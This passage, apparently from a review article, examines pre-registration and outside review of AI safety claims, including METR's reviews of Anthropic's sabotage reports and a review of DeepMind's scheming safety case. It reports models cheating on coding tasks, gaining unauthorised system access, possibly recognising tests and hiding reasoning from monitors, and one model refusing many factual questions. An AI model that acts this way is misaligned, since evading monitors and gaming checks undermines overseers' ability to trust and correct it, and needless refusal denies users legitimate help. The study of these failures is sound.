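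Of the 67 trials, 58 broke those rules. The trial reports correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial on average. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether each change made the treatment look better, so these figures measure undeclared changes rather than bias. They cite an earlier review covering eight studies of that question, in which switching outcomes favoured significant results in half the trials.

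Goldacre and colleagues then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 that they together received. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report. Editors at another journal considered switching outcomes acceptable if it left the main results unchanged. Checking one trial took one to seven hours, which helps explain why reviewers and readers seldom do it.

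### Registered reports and badges in psychology

In psychology, the largest difference comes from registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

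A registered report differs from an ordinary article in several ways. The authors commit to a plan, reviewers can improve it, and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. That promise alone could explain much of the gap, because ordinary journals prefer positive results and researchers often don't submit negative ones. Authors may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt.

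van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, tried to isolate the effect of the plan by leaving registered reports out. They took 193 studies that had earned a prize or a journal badge for pre-registration, and matched each with an unregistered study from the same year that cited similar work. Positive results made up 69% of the total in the registered studies and 68% in the others. Average effects were smaller in the registered studies (a correlation of 0.29 against 0.36), but chance could explain that difference.

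The two projects also counted results differently. Scheel and colleagues took one hypothesis per article and counted partial support as positive, while van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every test in the results section. This probably explains much of the gap between their figures for ordinary articles, 96% and 68%. Selective reporting may affect an article's main claim more than its dozens of minor tests, in which case the broader count would make any benefit of registration look smaller.

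Registered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116 for unregistered studies, and were more than twice as likely to include a calculation of how many participants they needed. The larger samples may matter more for reproducibility than the share of positive results, because a sample of 216 has a standard error about 27% smaller than one of 116, so the results of two teams using the larger sample would differ less by chance. But careful researchers may be more likely to register, and van den Akker and colleagues could not separate the effect of these researchers' habits from the effect of the plan.

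### Plans that authors did not follow

Researchers who register a plan often depart from it without telling readers. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined every article with a pre-registration badge in *Psychological Science* from early 2015 to late 2017. The articles relied on 38 plans, but 11 of these were too hard to identify or too vague to check. Researchers had followed two of the remaining 27 plans completely and disclosed every change to a third. They had made at least one change to each of the other 24 without fully disclosing it.

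Many of those changes involved choices that pre-registration is meant to control. In 13 studies the authors did not fully disclose changes to the statistical analysis, and in 12 they did not fully disclose changes to the rules for excluding participants. Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was ambiguous, and asked them to comment on the assessment. The articles were among the first to carry the badge, so practice may have improved since.

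Larger checks also found that papers often depart from their registered plans. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, from van den Akker's group, compares 459 plans with the articles that followed. Researchers left out at least one registered hypothesis in 52% of the studies, added at least one in 57%, and changed the direction of a prediction in 18%. In a separate project on 300 studies, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues found that papers departed from plans mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion rules.

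Advocates of pre-registration have made the same mistake. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko et al., 2023) presented 16 new findings from laboratories that used pre-registration, large samples and other careful practices, and reported that 86% of the effects replicated. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* cites the project as evidence that such practices can "drastically increase the replication rate".

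The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, the authors had claimed to pre-register the analyses behind their main conclusion but had not, and had chosen some measures and analyses after seeing the data. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, reported in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) that she found only a handful of the registrations the authors said existed for their pilot studies. She concluded that researchers should register if they find it helpful, but should not expect it to turn their results into solid science.

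The retraction does not show that pre-registration fails. Even without the false statements, the project could not have isolated the effect of pre-registration, because the laboratories adopted several practices at once and there was no comparison group that used none of them.

### Detailed plans and reviewed plans

A registration can be so vague that it rules out almost nothing. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. It looked for p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant, and which leaves too many results just past the threshold. The study found no sign that registration by itself reduced p-hacking, but it found less p-hacking when researchers had also filed a detailed analysis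 plan. Researchers who write detailed plans may be more scrupulous anyway, so this comparison has the same weakness as those in psychology.

Parapsychology, the study of claimed psychic abilities, provides an unusual test of pre-registration. If these abilities do not exist, every positive result is false, and sound experiments should produce about five false positives per 100 tests at the usual significance level. Since 2012, researchers have been able to register such experiments with a unit at the University of Edinburgh. Its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study, ask for changes to nearly all of them, and do not let researchers withdraw a plan once testing has begun.

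Wiseman and Watt compared these experiments with unregistered ones from the same journals. Researchers found support for 16 of 100 hypotheses in the registered experiments and 95 of 204 in the unregistered ones. In an earlier scheme, a parapsychology journal accepted papers based on their study plans. The corresponding rates were 8.4% for those papers and 28.4% for others.

The rate for studies with reviewed plans was 16%, much closer to the 5% expected if no psychic ability exists, but still about three times as high. Reviewing a plan does not prevent every problem in running a study, such as a participant glimpsing the answer. Researchers had posted no results for eight of the 53 registered confirmatory studies and had abandoned five more. The size of the difference is uncertain because Watt helped found the registry and experiments were not randomly assigned to it.

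The table compares the share of positive results across these projects. Wiseman and Watt also summarise the two projects in the middle of the table, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues. Both mixed registered reports with ordinary pre-registration.

| Project | What the registered group did | Positive, registered | Positive, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Irvin | Made a registry entry before publication | 8% | 57% |
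| Scheel and colleagues | Published registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Used either form | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Used either form | 48% | 66% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Filed a plan, usually without review | 69% | 68% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Filed a plan that administrators reviewed | 16% | 47% |

Only one project in the table found no difference, and it excluded registered reports and relied on self-policed registries. Wiseman and Watt suggest that registries work only when someone scrutinises the plans and authors cannot hide them. Their suggestion also fits the economics results, but the projects differ in subject, period and counting method as well.

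### Fewer false positives and closer agreement

A fall in false positives need not bring teams closer together. Suppose two teams independently test a false hypothesis, and each has a probability a of reporting a positive result. They reach the same verdict with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

When two teams independently test for an effect that does not exist, they agree 90.5% of the time if each has the intended false-positive rate of 5%. If selective reporting raises that rate to 50%, they agree only 50% of the time. If bias raises it to 95%, they again agree 90.5% of the time, but nearly always on the wrong answer.

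The same thing can happen with safety scores. In the earlier example, a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and a single run of 200 prompts has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. If every team published the lowest of ten runs, the results would be too low, but their standard deviation would be only about 1.2 points. Making each team commit to a single run would correct the average but raise the standard deviation to 2.1 points. If half the teams were critics who published the highest of their ten runs instead, the standard deviation would be about 3.5 points, and pre-registration would reduce it to 2.1. The effect on agreement therefore depends on whether the teams had been selecting results in the same direction.

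To measure agreement directly, researchers have to give many teams the same task. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2025) asked 146 teams to estimate how an American immigration programme had affected full-time work. Each team did the task three times, first with few instructions, then with a prescribed research design, and finally with both that design and data the organisers had cleaned. The researchers measured disagreement by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates.

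| Round | What the teams shared | Interquartile range, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the raw data | 3.1 |
| 2 | The same, plus a research design | 4.0 |
| 3 | The same design, plus cleaned data | 2.4 |

Prescribing the design did not narrow the spread of estimates, and Huntington-Klein and colleagues attribute this largely to teams that did not follow it exactly. A design can define which groups of people to compare, but each team still has to construct those groups from raw survey answers. If one team misreads an instruction and another codes a variable differently, their estimates can move further apart even though both believe they are following the design. Cleaned data removed many of those steps, so the teams had fewer chances to diverge.

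Even then, the range was only about a quarter smaller than in the first round. The teams did the rounds in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the change. The organisers wrote the design, so this tested a common plan rather than pre-registration.

A larger project suggests that separate plans would leave more room for disagreement. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) recruited 457 analysts to re-examine one claim from each of 100 published studies, with at least five analysts per claim. The analysts had the original data and chose their own methods. Of their estimates, 34% came within a narrow margin of the original result, although 74% of the analyses led to the same conclusion. Analysts who rated themselves as experts came no closer to the original results than the others did.

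The estimates would have differed just as much if each of those analysts had registered a method beforehand. The analysts made different reasonable choices and were not looking for a favourable result, so there was little selection for registration to remove. Results from experiments held up better than results from observational data (44% of estimates were within the margin, against 28%), probably because an experiment leaves fewer choices to the analyst. AI evaluations are experiments, but the Aczel project started from finished data, and much of the disagreement between AI teams arises earlier, when they set up and run the model.

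### Registered studies of AI

Machine-learning researchers tried a version of registered reports at two NeurIPS workshops, in 2020 and 2021. Authors submitted a proposal without results, reviewers judged the idea and the planned experiments, and authors whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments. The workshops showed that the format can work for machine learning. No known study has compared the resulting papers with ordinary ones, so the format's effect on reliability is unknown.

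Hofman and colleagues observed six doctoral students using their two-stage pre-registration form for machine-learning research. Five saw clear value in it. One student decided during training that another way of filling in missing data would be better, but kept the registered method. When asked what they would do if a model scored worse than expected on the final test, three students said they would adjust the model and test it again on the same data. The new score would be too optimistic unless they reported doing this. Two of those three had praised pre-registration, so approving of the idea did not guarantee that they understood what it forbids.

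The UK's AI Security Institute has used the word "preregistration" for its own testing since at least 2024. It plans tests and drafts reports in advance mostly for practical reasons, since it often has little time before a release. In the longer term, it aims to define beforehand which results would put a model above a danger threshold.

Drafting the conclusions early could make results more or less reliable. A team that has written "the model does not exceed the threshold" may read ambiguous transcripts as supporting that conclusion, unless the draft also contains the opposite conclusion and the result that would lead to it. The institute's 2024 account is evidence that a government evaluator can fit registration into a short testing window, but it does not show that the results became more reproducible, because it gives no figures on how often final reports depart from the plans.

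Automated safety tests can also follow a registered plan. Gringras registered one for the study of scaffolds and safety benchmarks described earlier, and declared the changes made to it along the way. That study had no unregistered version for comparison, so it cannot show what registration changed. None of the evidence in this section comes from a registered test in a developer's system card, the report a company publishes with a model.

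Studies with human participants are the most developed use of pre-registration in AI safety, because the researchers who run them follow the practices of medicine and psychology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a pre-registered trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The organisers randomly assigned 153 novices to have either internet access alone or internet access with language models. The tasks together represented the steps needed to build a virus from genetic material, and the main outcome was whether participants completed the core sequence.

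Four of the 77 people with language models achieved the registered outcome (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. But people with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, language models raised the success rate by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The organisers labelled this analysis post hoc, meaning they had not planned it in advance.

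The trial shows how registration can settle which result counts as the main one. A developer would prefer to emphasise the main outcome, and a critic could emphasise the cell-growing task. Because the organisers named the main outcome beforehand, readers know that nobody picked it to reassure or alarm them. Registration did not make that outcome informative, though, because there were only nine successes in total. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the models runs from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of six, so the trial can't rule out that language models nearly double the completion rate.

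The AI Security Institute's persuasion research had far more statistical power. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and mainly measured how far participants' opinions moved. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. With so many models, issues and prompting strategies, the researchers could have found many striking comparisons by chance, so a plan made before data collection is especially useful here. The large sample also makes the estimates more precise, but it would do so without registration.

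### What carries over to AI evaluation

AI researchers can also choose outcomes after the fact. Almost half of the later heart trials contained a positive result that the researchers could have promoted, and an AI team that tests a model on many benchmarks, prompts and settings has far more to choose from. Vaccaro compares fields by how many reasonable choices researchers have and how much each extra attempt costs. Experiments on people allow many choices but are expensive to repeat, while standard benchmarks are cheap to repeat but fix most of the choices. Experiments on AI agents are cheap to repeat and allow many choices, so registration could prevent more selection there than in psychology, and less on a fixed multiple-choice test.

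Vaccaro also cites the lower share of positive results in registered studies as early evidence that the reforms are working. That is plausible for registered reports and detailed plans, but much less certain for brief plans that nobody reviews, because van den Akker and colleagues found almost identical rates of positive results in their matched studies.

Registration in medicine mainly guards against false positives, because a drug company wants to show that its product works. In AI safety, the favoured result is often negative, since a developer that wants to release a model may prefer to find no dangerous ability. If registration reduced selective reporting by developers, findings of danger would therefore become more common. The larger samples in registered psychology studies are encouraging because small tests are more likely to miss a danger.

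Adherence to a registered plan should be easier to check in AI than in medicine. Goldacre and colleagues had to compare protocols with papers by hand and decide whether differently worded outcomes were the same. An AI team can register its test code and settings, and a program can then compare them with the logs of the final run. This check would catch a changed prompt or a dropped question in seconds. It wouldn't catch runs that the team left out of the logs, and someone would still have to decide whether the written conclusion matched the planned one.

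Registered reports are harder for AI developers to copy. Their results differ most from those of ordinary articles, probably in part because the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. A developer that files a plan can still leave an unwelcome result out of its system card. To get the same benefit, it would have to commit in advance to publishing the result of every registered test.

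The economics experiment suggests that shared materials do more than shared instructions to bring teams' results into agreement. The AI equivalent of cleaned data is a common package containing the questions, tools, answer-extraction program and scoring rules. Such a package could prevent errors like the faulty answer extraction in Singapore's first maths test. However, any fault in it would spread to every team, which is a good reason for at least one team to build its own.

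## How outsiders review AI safety claims

External reviews differ mainly in what the developer shares. A reviewer who sees only the finished safety report can object to its reasoning but usually has to trust its figures. Access to the raw data or the model lets a reviewer check the figures as well.

### Four forms of review

| Form | What the reviewer receives | What the reviewer produces | Can it reveal an irreproducible number? |
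|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the argument | The report, sometimes with confidential passages | Objections to definitions, logic and conclusions | Rarely, and only if the number conflicts with other published information |
| Checking the data | Logs, transcripts or survey answers | A recount or a corrected figure | Yes, if the error lies in counting, scoring or reporting |
| Rerunning the tests | The developer's code and prompts, and the same version of the model | A second measurement by the same method | Yes, but a rerun repeats any fault built into the test |
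| Running independent tests | The model | A new measurement by another method | Only indirectly, because a gap may come from the difference in method |

These forms of review can make up for one another's weaknesses. In the 2024 tests of Llama 3.1, Singapore's maths score was faulty, and rerunning its code would only have repeated the error. The teams corrected the score by comparing independent runs and then reading the transcripts.

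Preparing data for outside reviewers can expose a mistake before they have read any of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, which nobody could have discovered from the July announcement. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

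### METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assesses sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It rates this risk as "very low" but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It describes the exercise as practice for an Anthropic policy that will require similar arguments about risk for more capable models.

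METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared the same day as Anthropic's report, after two months of work. METR had received the full report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below a danger threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm or reject each item on a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. To test Anthropic's answers, METR planned to interview employees who had not seen those answers, but it completed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

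METR then asked for more detail in five areas:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring systems
- a deceptive persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how much more computation had gone into training each new model
- whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning
- whether any employee had reported concerns about the report.

The question about written reasoning led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic partly relied on reading this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out of the text while still acting on it. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible, but when METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found that this might not be true. As with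 the fourth incident, the developer found the error in its own records because an outsider had asked about it. METR could not have found the error on its own, nor could it directly verify Anthropic's estimates of training computation.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so the two sides settled more issues than the difference between these counts.

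The main remaining disagreement was about what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a goal, may be simple enough to need no written reasoning. If so, the model could have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it knew they were tests. METR still considered this unlikely to lead to serious sabotage, given Opus 4's limited abilities.

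Bowman and colleagues largely accepted the review, though they did not agree with every concern and thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements. They say the drafting and review process led to substantial revisions to their threat models and to changes in training meant to make models' reasoning easier to monitor.

### Two versions of the March 2026 review

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR received a draft on 11 February 2026, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed each version separately and published both reviews, so readers can see what the revision achieved.

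METR published two reviews titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* in 2026, the first covering the February version of the report and the second covering the March version. In both, METR calls an issue "significant" if it adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim without changing the report's main conclusion. The last five rows of the table give METR's rating of Anthropic's reasoning and then its level of agreement with the claim.

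| | February version | March version |
|---|---|---|
| Significant issues | 8 | 6 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 9 |
| Claim 1: Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues; mostly agree | Sufficient; agree |
| Claim 2: tests of the model's behaviour found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient; agree | Sufficient; agree |
| Claim 3: the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues; uncertain | Significant issues; uncertain |
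| Claim 4: the model's limited ability to plan and to reason in secret makes ambitious sabotage very difficult | Significant issues; agree | Significant issues; agree |
| Conclusion: the risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues; agree | Significant issues; agree |

Most of the objections that METR dropped were ones Anthropic could meet by writing a better argument. For Claim 1, Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for success. METR pointed out that dangerous goals could also arise in other stages. Another dropped objection was that Anthropic had not specified which abilities a model would need for sabotage. The minor ones included Anthropic's failure to give reasons for two of its statements.

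Most of the remaining objections would have required new experiments to answer. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test and how this affected its behaviour, and to measure the model's hidden reasoning after training it to reason that way. In the one exception, METR asked Anthropic to state that its conclusion assumed no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. This would have taken one sentence, but the objection still stood in March.

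METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment (the set of tests behind Claims 2 and 3), meaning the probability that it would detect a real problem. Anthropic had placed Opus 4.6 in many simulated situations and found no dangerous goals, but METR expected that the model could tell such situations were artificial. METR also knew that the assessment had missed lesser misbehaviour, and thought it might have missed worse behaviour too. While testing the models on programming tasks, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. That comparison is rough because METR had used different software and different checks for the two models.

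Two parties can disagree about how often tests would detect dangerous goals in a model and still agree that the risk is very low. Suppose that there is a 1% chance before testing that a model has such goals, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1% if the tests would detect the goals 90% of the time, and to 0.8% if they would detect them only 20% of the time. Someone might call both figures "very low", but in the second case nearly all the reassurance comes from the initial assumption of 1%. METR did rely on other evidence, writing that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

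Anthropic had used a test called SHADE-Arena to report how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In private correspondence, it then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected faults. METR disclosed the problem in its review but gave no corrected score.

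### A survey of sixteen employees

In a separate risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of the company's tests in this area had become too easy for the models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

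METR had already questioned this figure in March. Three of the 16 had at first thought it likely, and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, and METR's March reviews state that all five then changed their answers. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, Anthropic supplied the list of questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was therefore fifteen negative answers and one missing answer. METR's March reviews, written with less information, had repeated the mistake.

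The survey's design mattered more than the missing answer. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so the result would have been the same if all of them had put the chance at 40%. They could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one table had questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any corrections could only move the result toward lower risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but it had only Anthropic's summaries of them.

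In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had reported that the publicly available model was automating a key field of research. The two parties reached the same conclusion, which counts as inferential reproducibility, but a reader who knew only that METR agreed would overestimate how well Anthropic had supported its claim.

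METR again published two versions. The second removes the complaint about the missing answer, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. The complaints about the survey's design remain, since Anthropic would have had to run a new survey to answer them.

### The August 2026 report

Six months later, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). The new assessment covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, a possibility METR had raised in both of its sabotage reviews.

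METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report with very different amounts of information. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. For the section on automated research, METR also had extensive internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR analysed data supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees.

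This access allowed METR to compare a public statement with the estimate behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about whether the true figure exceeded two.

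METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot check this judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). KSL reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that the details could help other companies go faster.

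### The review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth (the ability to escape oversight as well as the most skilled humans could) and situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and what surroundings it is in).
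2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind published the tests it used to support the second premise, so outsiders could in principle rerun them. The first premise is a claim about how severe harm comes about, which no test of Gemini could establish.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outsiders found when they examined the safety case. Each worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intent of the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Their work was therefore almost entirely reading the argument, and the steps they list do not include rerunning DeepMind's tests.

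The six reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method engineers developed for other safety-critical industries. It breaks a safety case into claims, the arguments that connect them, and the evidence that supports them. Reviewers then search for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a claim if left unanswered. The six first read the case separately and noted their concerns. Two of them then checked the logic, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work. The team also sketched its own accounts of how severe harm could occur and built counter-arguments to the case.

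The reviewers found that the case left important terms undefined. DeepMind had not said how much damage counts as severe, so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and other software around it. DeepMind had limited the case to internal deployment, which could mean use by a few research teams or by a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Android and Gmail. The reviewers also could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on release or had written it as research.

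The reviewers also disputed the first premise. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. In response, the reviewers cited two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, because the usual checks failed to stop one bad change by someone with access to an important system.

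DeepMind's premise was that severe harm requires stealth, and the CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample. The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it does not qualify. Both incidents were accidents rather than sabotage, so they do not show how often a hostile change would get through, but one clear exception to the premise is enough to put the burden of proof back on the developer. DeepMind had also labelled its support for the claim about human employees "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy.

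Two members of the team tried to weigh DeepMind's test results with confirmation theory, which compares how likely a result would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The exercise made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they found the outputs "not directly useful". They recommend it only if time permits.

These objections would stand even if all of DeepMind's test scores were reproducible. The reviewers' most damaging criticism concerned the first premise, whereas a rerun would check the scores behind the second. The review would also probably have missed an incorrect score.

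### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies ran the tests through the developer interface and relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with them.

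OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of difficult factual questions. As a result, they made few false statements, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors. OpenAI interpreted the refusals as a sign that Claude was aware of its uncertainty, but also as a limit on its usefulness. The Claude models did well when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions. They did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

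Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most of its simulated scenarios. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about drugs and weapons. Anthropic concluded that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned, although all of them did something concerning in some tests. OpenAI noted that GPT-5, which it released after the testing, had improved in several areas that Anthropic criticised.

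Both companies warned readers against treating the results as a precise ranking. Each knew its own models far better than its competitor's, and a team that spends months developing tests on one model may fit them to that model without noticing. A ranking can also depend heavily on the scoring rule. On the factual questions, Claude looks better if refusals count as harmless than if they count as failures to answer.

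Anthropic and OpenAI each used its own tests on the other's models, so the exchange provided little evidence about whether either company's published figures were reproducible. The companies could have tested that by running the same evaluation on the same model without seeing each other's results. The exchange did provide evidence about each model from a team with no commercial reason to flatter it. Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 is more convincing than the same verdict from OpenAI would have been, because a competitor has an incentive to find fault.

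### Three levels of disclosure for conference papers

The reviews of Anthropic and DeepMind happened because the companies chose to invite or permit them. Vishwarupe and colleagues want the NeurIPS conference to require some form of checking for publication. Authors would list every safety claim they make about a frontier model and choose a level of disclosure for each. They would also state which version of the model they tested, in what environment, and with which surrounding software.

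The table takes their example of a red team that found no weapons uplift above the danger threshold through the three levels.

| Level | What the authors disclose | What they may then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The test questions or safe substitutes, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for a rerun | That the model is below the threshold, with full ordinary support |
| Controlled | The full protocol, and the threshold with the reasons for it, to a confidential panel; a summary and the reasons for secrecy to everyone else | That the model is below the threshold, with strong but qualified support |
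| Restricted | Only the claim itself and the reasons why not even a panel can see the evidence | That a red team did the work, as background; the authors may not use it to show that the model is below the threshold or safe to release |

The controlled level would suit this claim best, because the test questions are too dangerous to publish. A panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI safety institutes would examine the material and publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate. A single expert could handle less dangerous material, such as a large set of ordinary test prompts. The panel could write its statement after reading the protocol and data, without rerunning the test, so its approval would not necessarily mean anyone had reproduced the result.

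Vishwarupe and colleagues answer several objections. One is that the most important safety tests are too dangerous to share. They reply that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine sensitive material in confidence. Another is that a reproducible test may reveal little about how a model behaves in actual use. They reply that the required description of the test setting would at least show readers how far the test conditions differ from actual use.

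They are less convincing on the objection that companies would publish elsewhere. They argue that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate website does not. That may hold for research papers, but Anthropic used its own channels to publish all the risk reports that METR reviewed, so the conference rule would not have applied to any of them.

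The panel could also leak secrets or become too close to the companies. To prevent this, members would serve fixed three-year terms, stay out of cases involving anyone they had worked with in the previous five years, and leave a record each time they opened a file. But Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that qualified reviewers are few and that some have ties to the companies, so strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further.

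Reviews would begin with a pilot of at most five papers a year. If each paper took as much work as the DeepMind review, the pilot would need about 20 person-months, or roughly three to four months of full-time work from each panel member. Reviewing a single claim should take less time than reviewing a whole safety case, but the DeepMind reviewers did not have to check any confidential data, and doing so could add time.

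## What outside review has been shown to change

METR found six significant issues in Anthropic's March 2026 sabotage report. Another team might have found six different ones, or none. No known study has had two teams independently review the same AI safety report, so the evidence on how much reviewers agree comes from peer review at conferences and journals.

### Two committees judge the same papers

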